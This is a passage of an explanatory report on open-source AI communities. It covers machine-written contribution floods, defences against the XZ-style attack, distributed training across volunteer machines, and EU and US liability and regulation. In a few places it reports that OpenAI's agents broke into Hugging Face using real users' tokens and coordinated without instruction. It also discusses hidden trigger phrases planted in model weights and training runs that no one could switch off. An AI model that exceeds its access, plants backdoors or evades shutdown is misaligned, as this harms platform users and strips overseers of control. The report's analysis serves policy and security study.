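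*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the political fight over open models that the break-in set off. In OpenAI's first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue has a business to defend, but the events partly support his claim. A large closed company lost control of its own models, and the open platform noticed first. However, the agents got in because the platform lets strangers upload data for its servers to process, as any open platform must.

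### Machine-written contributions

Most people who send machine-written code to open projects mean no harm, but they use up maintainers' time. In February 2026 GitHub described the problem in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. An AI tool can produce a proposed change in seconds, while checking one takes a person as long as before. (The title refers to 1993, when new users began to flood the discussion network Usenet all year round and not only when university terms began.)

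The best-known case is curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose project paid rewards for reports of security holes. The project received a flood of machine-written reports, each of which took hours to check. Danjou, in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, says that fewer than 5 per cent of reports were real, and that seven once arrived within sixteen hours. The project ended the rewards in early 2026.

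Other projects have restricted who can contribute. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, reports that Ghostty, a program for typing commands, began permanently banning people who submit bad AI-generated code. It later moved towards invitation-only contributions. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every change an outsider proposes. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is now the easy part. The web browser Ladybird stopped accepting public proposals on 5 June, according to CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*.

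Ruiz's question matters for open communities because many people got started by doing the easy part. A maintainer who corrects a beginner's clumsy code may gain a useful colleague a year later, but wastes the evening if a machine wrote the code and the sender never read it.

The evidence comes mainly from maintainers' own accounts, and famous projects probably attract more junk than others. But Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, many of them obscure, reports the same increase in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*. GitHub has been more guarded, perhaps partly because it sells an AI coding assistant, and heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* criticises it for not naming the problem clearly.

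AI research projects could have a harder time than these. A reviewer can often test an ordinary bug fix in minutes, but a claim that some change makes training 5 per cent faster may take an expensive experiment to check. Marin requires contributors to first run a small test and write down what they expect, which should help, although an agent can write a convincing prediction too.

Agents can also pass for people. During the July break-in, they used tokens belonging to real Hugging Face users, so they would have looked like existing members. The XZ attacker needed two years of competent work and some invented supporters. With agents, one person might be able to run many such identities across many projects at once. This is speculative, but the 700 agents did divide up work and coordinate without anyone telling them to. A flood of poor contributions also leaves maintainers exhausted and grateful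 for competent help, which an attacker can then offer, as Jia Tan did.

### Defences and what they cost newcomers

Most security measures for volunteer projects are old and well understood, but several of them also keep out the people an open community wants to attract.

| Defence | Effect in the cases above | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Can expose an altered copy of a file, but Jia Tan made the official XZ releases and could have signed them | Almost none |
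| A second reviewer for each change | Might have caught part of the XZ attack | Longer waits |
| Graded permissions | Limit what a new or stolen account can do, but Jia Tan had reached the top grade | Months of proving themselves |
| Invitation or vouching | Stops floods of junk and throwaway accounts | People who know nobody can't get in |
| Paid maintainers | Would have taken some of the pressure off Collin | None, and they may get faster answers |

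A digital signature on a release shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. After the XZ attack, the developers of Arch Linux stopped using the packaged release and began building XZ from the public source code, which anyone can inspect. This protects against scripts that appear only in the package, but not against harmful code that a maintainer hides in the source.

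Many small projects have no second reviewer, and having one helps only if that person has time to read carefully. Four days after the first harmful XZ release, Jia Tan broke a security feature with a tiny typo. The project's records list Collin as having added the change, so Collin may well have looked at it and missed the error, though Jia Tan may have forged the entry.

GitHub now lets projects accept proposals only from approved collaborators, or turn proposals off completely. The code-review company CodeRabbit describes a gentler option that caps the number of proposals and exempts trusted contributors. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, has built Vouch, a system in which an existing maintainer has to vouch for each newcomer. GitHub admits that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

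Checking everyone's identity would be worse still. It would have driven away some of the people who do good work under nicknames, such as bloc97, and a well-funded attacker can obtain false identity documents.

Paying maintainers is the only measure in the table that makes participation easier for newcomers, but it needs a sponsor. It also isn't sufficient, since OpenAI's on-call staff were presumably well paid and still let the test continue after the June alarm.

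For most communities, the sensible compromise is to limit who can publish releases while keeping proposals open. They could require two people to approve new software or weights before release, and leave the discussion channels open to everyone. EleutherAI already works roughly like this. Communities can also store models in formats such as SafeTensors, which hold only weights and cannot run code, without making it harder for newcomers to take part.

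### Does public code get more inspection?

Defenders of open participation reply that more people check public work. They often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The slides for CS4157, a programming course, present this line alongside the XZ case.

The case supports both sides. Freund could trace a slow program back to its cause because the code was public, whereas a customer of a closed product might only have been able to complain to the seller. Yet nobody had noticed anything wrong with Jia Tan in more than two years. Testing tools at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, reported errors in early March, and Jia Tan answered them with a fake fix. Public code lets people investigate, but somebody still needs a reason to do so, which for Freund was a concern about speed.

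The reply is much weaker for model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers and tell what they do. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. With ordinary software, a suspicious user can often rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the distributed copy. Repeating Marin's largest training run would take hundreds of chips and several months, so hardly anyone could check its weights this way, even with all the code and data.

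## Can volunteers train large models without a shared data centre?

No volunteer can offer hundreds of chips for several months, but many people and small companies own a few chips that sit idle part of the time. In distributed training, they connect these chips over the ordinary internet to train one model together. The largest such run so far produced a model with 72 billion parameters in early 2026. The organisers rewarded contributors for their computing power, so these were not volunteers in the usual sense. The model is about as good as one Meta released in 2023.

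### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to give each machine a full copy. Each machine processes its own share of the text, computes a correction to every parameter, and exchanges these corrections with the others. All the machines then apply the average correction, so they start the next step with identical copies. A large run can repeat this process hundreds of thousands of times.

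The corrections take up about as much space as the model. A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, so sending its corrections over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. A training step in a data centre can take less than a second (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*), so machines linked by that connection would spend nearly all their time waiting.

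Home connections are much slower than that. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are a second problem, because a training step can't finish until every machine has sent its results. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta controlled all the chips. Volunteers can also switch off their computers whenever they like.

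### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that most later projects have built on. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own text for H steps. Site i then has slightly different weights, θᵢ. The k sites share how far each has moved and take the average:

Δ = (1/k) × the sum of (θ − θᵢ) over all sites

A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

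If machines exchange corrections every 100 steps, the 160-second transfer adds only 1.6 seconds per step. In INTELLECT-1, an early run described below, 100 steps took about 38 minutes, or 23 seconds each. At that pace, machines on a one-gigabit connection would be idle about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent if they exchanged corrections at every step.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart while they train alone. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites could communicate 500 times less and still match ordinary training. But Epoch AI estimates from later measurements that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

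Projects also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the corrections into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its place in the block, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, about 146 times smaller. Each machine keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small corrections that keep recurring in the same direction are eventually sent.

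These methods still require each site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. In *Agora*, Pluralis Research instead divides the model's layers among machines. Each machine runs its own layers and passes the result to the next. These results are large too, so Pluralis compresses them about a hundredfold.

### The main runs

A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The last column of the table uses this rule.

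| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the computers | Open to anyone? | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 companies and individuals | No | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | No | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants | Yes | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | Yes | 3 × 10²² |

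Prime Intellect, which later ran the speedrun experiments with AI agents, organised the training of INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes machines in five countries on three continents, with up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips working at once. The machines exchanged corrections every 100 steps and sent each number in a quarter of the usual space, which together reduced traffic 400-fold. Even when training spanned continents, the chips were busy 83 per cent of the time. The model was weak, scoring 32.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25. Meta's older and smaller Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 after training on twice as much text.

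Nous Research, where two of YaRN's inventors worked, attempted a much larger training run. In *Democratizing AI*, it announced that it would train a model called Consilience on 20 trillion tokens. Its compression method, which resembles the one used for JPEG images, converts recent corrections to the model into wave patterns, picks out the strongest, and sends only whether each is positive or negative. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 per cent of the plan, and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous had deliberately left out the final stage of training that usually raises test scores, which may partly explain the low score. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous said that the run had proved the method worked and that it would turn to smaller experiments and to fine-tuning a model from ByteDance.

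Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that distributed training can produce a decent large model. Templar started the training run on 12 September 2025, according to its *Checkpoint One*. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging corrections. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, a similar model trained in one data centre. It did slightly worse than both on several other tests. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024.

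Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Turnout was lower than the organisers had planned, so they extended the training schedule midway.

Pluralis-8B came closer to training by volunteers on home computers. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the run got 63 per cent as much training from its computing power as a data centre would have, and that the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way. But the run was much smaller than Covenant-72B, and smaller even than INTELLECT-1.

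Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Contributors' machines can generate the attempts and send back text, while a few central machines update the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way in a run that anyone could join. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the run. Later tests suggested that the trained model was worse than the one the project started from, though the distributed method may not have been the cause.

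Templar's successor replaced joint training with a competition. In *Teutonic-I 10B*, Dendrite Holdings describes how contestants spent 70 days in the summer of 2026 training on their own hardware to beat the current best model. The winner had 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's score. But the score is hard to interpret because the developers don't name the datasets or report whether anyone checked them for test questions. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, the network's founder had talked of training a trillion-parameter model.

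### Checking work from strangers' machines

A participant might send random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's work, or try to sabotage the model. Early projects mostly avoided the problem by choosing participants they trusted. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer training run on consumer hardware that admitted only machines on an approved list and assumed their calculations were correct.

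Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which tests whether a contribution improves the model. A validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies one participant's corrections, and measures again. It also checks whether the corrections help more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If they don't, the participant probably copied them or skipped the work, and gets a negative score. To save time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running rating of everyone. It also scales down unusually large corrections so that nobody can dominate the average.

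This should catch most cheats, because useless corrections don't improve predictions. It is weaker against a patient attacker, whose corrections could improve predictions on ordinary text and still plant a hidden trigger phrase.

Nous Research's approach is to give two machines the same work and compare the results. However, machines that do the work correctly can still get slightly different answers, because chips round numbers differently and add them up in different orders. Nous therefore has to set a limit on the difference it allows, and a limit that is too strict rejects honest participants, while one that is too loose lets an attacker alter the model slightly in every round. Nous calls a practical version of this check "still an open problem".

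Duplicating all the work also leaves only half the machines to train the model. In a run with 320 machines, 160 would do nothing but check the others. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a method that takes less computing power, for runs that divide the layers among machines, as Pluralis does. Verifiers inspect the signals passing between layers and can temporarily replace a suspicious one with a running average of earlier signals. In the paper's tests, replacing honest signals by mistake had no visible effect on training. The method needs a stable period of training before the public joins, so somebody has to run the first part on trusted machines.

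### How far behind are these runs?

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, and training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³. EU law adds duties for developers at 10²⁵ operations, so INTELLECT-1 used roughly 1/170 of that level and Covenant-72B about 1/21.

The biggest companies train models with far more computation than Covenant-72B used. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, which would be about 2,700 times as many.

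Distributed runs have also used less compute than an open community can get from donated chips in one place. Marin's latest model uses about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B took. A community that can get time on a large cluster should probably use it, even though it then depends on the cluster's owner.

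### Could anyone find or stop such a run?

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on the size of data centres. Officials can find a site that uses as much electricity as a town, inspect it, and order its owner to stop. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this approach still works when a company divides a training run among several of its own sites, because one owner remains in charge. It might not work for a community training run with hundreds of small contributors in different countries. There would be no single site to inspect or owner to instruct, and if some machines shut down, others could take over their work.

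The network traffic from this kind of training is also difficult to spot. Someone could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each order small enough to avoid attention. Kryś and colleagues suggest watching how much data a group of chips exchanges and with whom, but this would require rival cloud companies to share information. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated only about every 38 minutes, and a developer who wanted to avoid detection could make those intervals longer or less regular.

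None of the runs so far has been as hard to stop as this suggests, because each relied on a few central services:

- Pluralis-8B had one program, called the Authorizer, that approved every machine and could presumably have turned them all away.
- Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged corrections through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose whose work counted.
- Consilience coordinated its machines through a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single computer controls, but Nous decided who could join.

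Covenant-72B also ran on a blockchain, Bittensor, whose supporters say that nobody controls it. The company behind the model later left the network, and the company's founder, Sam Dare, said of this claim, "That promise is a lie" (quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*). Dare was in a dispute with the network and had reasons to be harsh. If the complaint is right, though, officials could have contacted whoever controlled the network.

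Developers want to remove these central points, but Kryś and colleagues found that none had fully done so by mid-2025. Pluralis also wants to build models that nobody can copy because each participant holds only some of the layers. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that spreading a model across independent machines would reduce the risks from advanced AI. It would help prevent theft, since a thief could not steal the whole model from one participant. But outside researchers could not download and study the model either, so it would not have open weights. Nobody could switch it off alone, and it would stop only if enough participants left.

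*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposal to make evasion harder by registering and monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. This would cover a typical participant in Covenant-72B, whose eight B200s are slightly above the limit. A home computer in the Pluralis run would be far below it, and a limit low enough to include home computers would mean registering millions of people's gaming machines.

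Slow links are the weakest of the usual reasons for expecting distributed runs to stay far behind, which also include cost and the difficulty of coordinating strangers. Epoch AI thinks that existing techniques, used together, could support much larger runs than today's, and Covenant-72B lost only about 5 per cent of its time to communication. Cost is a better argument, because someone still has to provide the chips. Distributed runs could also stay behind because companies can adopt any improvement themselves. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over fairly ordinary connections.

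### What growth would change the answer?

In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. One more year of 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B would bring them to almost exactly 10²⁵ operations.

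Growth seems to have slowed, however. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far less than either.

Past projects give some idea of how much computing power a distributed network could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. Epoch AI calculates that the same computing power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is about 40 times what was used to train Covenant-72B but only 1/25 of what was used for Grok 4, and AI training would probably use the machines less efficiently. Bitcoin, which pays people to run computers, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a leading model today. Unpaid volunteers are therefore unlikely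 to provide enough computing power for a leading model, but a network that paid as well as Bitcoin could. Epoch AI doesn't expect distributed projects to gather that much this decade.

A group could also avoid most of the computation by starting from a model a company has already released. Kryś and colleagues think that later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, are especially suited to scattered machines. A network too small to pretrain a model like Kimi K3 might still be able to improve Kimi K3 at a particular task, including a dangerous one. A rule based on the size of the network's own training run might not cover this.

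## Who is responsible for a model that a community builds?

Suppose that 300 volunteers in 38 countries train a language model. They have a Discord server and some borrowed chips, and a doctoral student in Lyon coordinates the work. They have no company, charity or other legal entity. The model has 8 billion parameters and learns from 3 trillion tokens of text. The student uploads it to Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A small company in Spain fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text and sells an app that answers questions about medicines. The app recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient who follows the advice ends up in hospital.

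The case is invented, but BigScience was similar. It had no legal entity either, and the 308 contributors whose locations it mapped lived in 38 countries. After an accident like this in the EU, it is likely that the student should have documented the model, that the patient can sue the Spanish company, and that whoever has the password to the Hugging Face account can correct the model or take it down. If an anonymous user had modified the model instead, the patient might have nobody to sue.

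### Who is the provider?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, on its "provider". The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. These duties apply wherever the provider is based.

In its guidelines on interpreting these rules, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, treats more than 10²³ training operations as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, the volunteers used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, so their model probably counts. EleutherAI's largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²², which is below that threshold.

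Under the guidelines, when several people or organisations develop a model for a collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the collaboration itself. A platform does not become the provider just because someone uploads a model to it. The coordinator of BigScience was arguably Hugging Face, which has lawyers, while the coordinator of the 300 volunteers is a student who may have done little more than schedule meetings and keep the task list.

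The student might avoid the Act's obligations in two ways. First, the Act does not apply to models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's website, reads this exemption generously, to include work aimed "primarily" at releasing a model as a scientific artefact. But "primarily" is weaker than "sole", and volunteers whose licence allows commercial use will find it hard to argue that research was their only purpose. The Commission has acknowledged that people need guidance on this exemption.

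A model also only reaches the market if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The guide points to the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. On that reading, the volunteers have no duties at all. A non-profit that releases models regularly, with a company paying for the chips, is in a weaker position. The guide calls the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that the guidelines don't bind the courts, so the student can't be sure of the answer before someone brings a case.

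### What open-source models are exempt from

Any provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply even to open-source releases, because published weights reveal little about the training text. A provider whose release is not open source must also write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

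To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can't charge for access. The Act does not require the provider to release the training data or code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The licence test still excludes several models that people call open. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from businesses above a revenue threshold, and Cohere's later Aya weights are for non-commercial use only. BLOOM's status is less clear, because the Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk, and BLOOM's long list of forbidden uses may go further than that.

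The rules also apply oddly to a project that has ended, such as BLOOM. The model took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations to train, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If BLOOM has a provider in the legal sense, somebody will need to check its data summary and copyright policy by then, years after the working groups stopped meeting.

### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

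| Training operations | Where | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | EU | A language model probably counts as general-purpose |
| More than a third of the original model's training | EU | Someone who modifies a model probably becomes the provider of the new version |
| More than 10²⁵ | EU | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemptions end |
| More than 10²⁶ | California | The developer has to report on the model and on serious incidents |

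If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, an EU provider must test it with adversarial methods, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider must estimate the computation before a large training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed the threshold. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers this, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

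Marin's largest run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the total counted towards the threshold also includes computation used to generate artificial training text, unless that text is publicly available. Some of the duties fit open weights badly. Protecting a model from theft makes little sense when anyone can download it, and a developer can't see incidents on other people's machines.

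The Spanish company's fine-tuning used about 1/30,000 of the computation used to train the original model, far too little to make the company the provider of a new model. To qualify, it would have had to fine-tune on about a trillion tokens of medical text. The company is still the provider of the app, which the Act treats as a "system" with separate rules. The strictest of those rules take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

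When the original developer hasn't disclosed how much computation it used, and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A group could therefore use as much computation as Marin's largest run to modify a model with systemic risk and stay below the threshold. In the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, training on about 300 million tokens, roughly one 1,800th of the original training text, was enough to teach a filtered model some of the missing material. The Commission reasons that a large modification is likely to change a model significantly, which is true, but a small one can change how dangerous it is. In its guidelines, the Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it.

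California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times as many as Marin's largest run. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A group that fine-tunes someone else's huge model is not covered unless it uses that much computation itself.

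The revenue test protects non-profits from the heaviest duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A charity with free access to a very large cluster could release a model as capable as a company's and have far fewer legal duties. That is hypothetical for now, since no open community has come near 10²⁶ operations.

### What changed in the EU in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's list of the main changes, includes none to the open-source exemptions for models. The 10²⁵ threshold also seems to be unchanged, though Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments wanted to update it and that tens of models would soon cross it. If the Commission raised the threshold, Marin could use more training compute before crossing it.

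One amendment does matter to communities that build image generators. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce such material and whose provider lacks adequate safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as the example. Providers must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass a safeguard without "significant technical modification". This suggests a community must do more than add a filter that users can switch off, but it may not have to stop someone who retrains the weights.

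The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, which enforces the rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). With so few evaluators and those companies to deal with, the office is unlikely to pursue a student in Lyon, but a university's lawyer would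 not rely on that.

### Whom can the patient sue?

The patient would have to seek compensation under ordinary liability law, not the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product is responsible for the product's defects, including those that come from the free software. The patient's obvious claim is therefore against the Spanish company, and the volunteers are probably safe from this kind of claim. If the company goes bankrupt, the patient may get nothing.

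Someone could still claim the volunteers were negligent, for example if they knew about a serious fault and published the model anyway. The Apache licence disclaims liability, but the patient never agreed to it. In practice, a lawyer would look for volunteers who can be identified, have money and made a decision they could be held responsible for. That again points to the student, and perhaps the university that employs them.

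American courts have dealt with online groups that have no legal entity, mostly in disputes about cryptocurrency. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, whose members ran a trading service through online votes. The court let the agency serve the lawsuit through the group's help chat and discussion forum. It treated the group as an association that could be sued, and in 2023 ordered it to pay about 644,000 dollars. In a separate case over the group's predecessor, a federal judge in California let customers argue that holders of its voting tokens were partners, which could make each of them liable for the group's debts.

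A group with no legal entity can still be sued, and lacking one can leave its members more exposed to liability. The comparison with token holders has limits, because they could hope for a share of the profits, and a volunteer research project has none to share. Some American states also protect members of non-profit associations from liability for the group's acts if they did nothing wrong themselves. A contributor who only corrected translations has little to worry about, but might still need a lawyer to confirm that.

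None of this helps if an anonymous user removes the model's refusals, uploads the result and disappears. That person may be fully responsible in law, but no one can enforce that responsibility without identifying them.

Taking the model down is easier than compensating the patient. The student can delete the files, Hugging Face can remove the page, and the Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but none of them can delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Correcting the model is harder than taking it down, because a better version needs chips and people, and the volunteers may have lost their cluster and moved on to other things. No law obliges a community to keep chips or people available to make corrections.

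### Federal rules made for companies

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. The government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another.

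That kind of pressure depends on a company that can switch a model off. It would do little about weights that a community has already published, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Early access would also be awkward for Marin, for the same reason as a staged release. Open communities' models are probably too far behind the best ones for the government to ask for early access. The communities can't easily check, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

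The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), signed on 29 September, also depends on companies, and its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures may improve the open weights that Meta and Nvidia publish, but the accord places no duty on people who later modify those weights or on a community that trains its own.

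### The argument over open weights in summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and within days people in Washington were arguing about whether to restrict open models. According to Perrigo, Axios had reported on 20 July that the administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions worried that open models, whose safeguards can be removed, would match the agents' abilities within months.

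On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, as Scott (2026) recounts in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Nvidia argued that defenders must be able to inspect and run advanced AI on their own machines, and cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but Nvidia also sells the chips those models would run on.

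Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed, and to judge from the results how risky open models are. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if open competitors had to wait. The proposal is still reasonable, because a release can't be undone. The difficulty for a community is practical, since somebody would have to pay for the tests and decide what happens if the model fails.

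A ban would also face legal trouble. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect speech anyway. Volunteers would probably have a more sympathetic free-speech case than a company selling a product. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban.

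No general ban had followed by early December. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill is much milder than a ban, though it could make some sponsors nervous about projects built on Chinese weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

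### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Two earlier cases, both involving datasets, show what happens when a community release goes wrong. The first is LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion image addresses with captions, which LAION released in March 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained links to child sexual abuse material.

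Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not inspect them directly. He compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, and child-protection organisations checked the matches. He found more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000.

LAION took the dataset down at once, 21 months after releasing it. It had been given some warning in 2021, when Abeba Birhane and colleagues found pornographic and violent material in a smaller LAION dataset. LAION released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later in August 2024, after working with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada and removing 2,236 links.

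LAION asked people to delete the old version of the dataset but could not make them. Models already trained on it were a bigger problem, because removing a link from the dataset doesn't change their weights. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed that model from Hugging Face around the time of the corrected release, but other users put copies of it back online.

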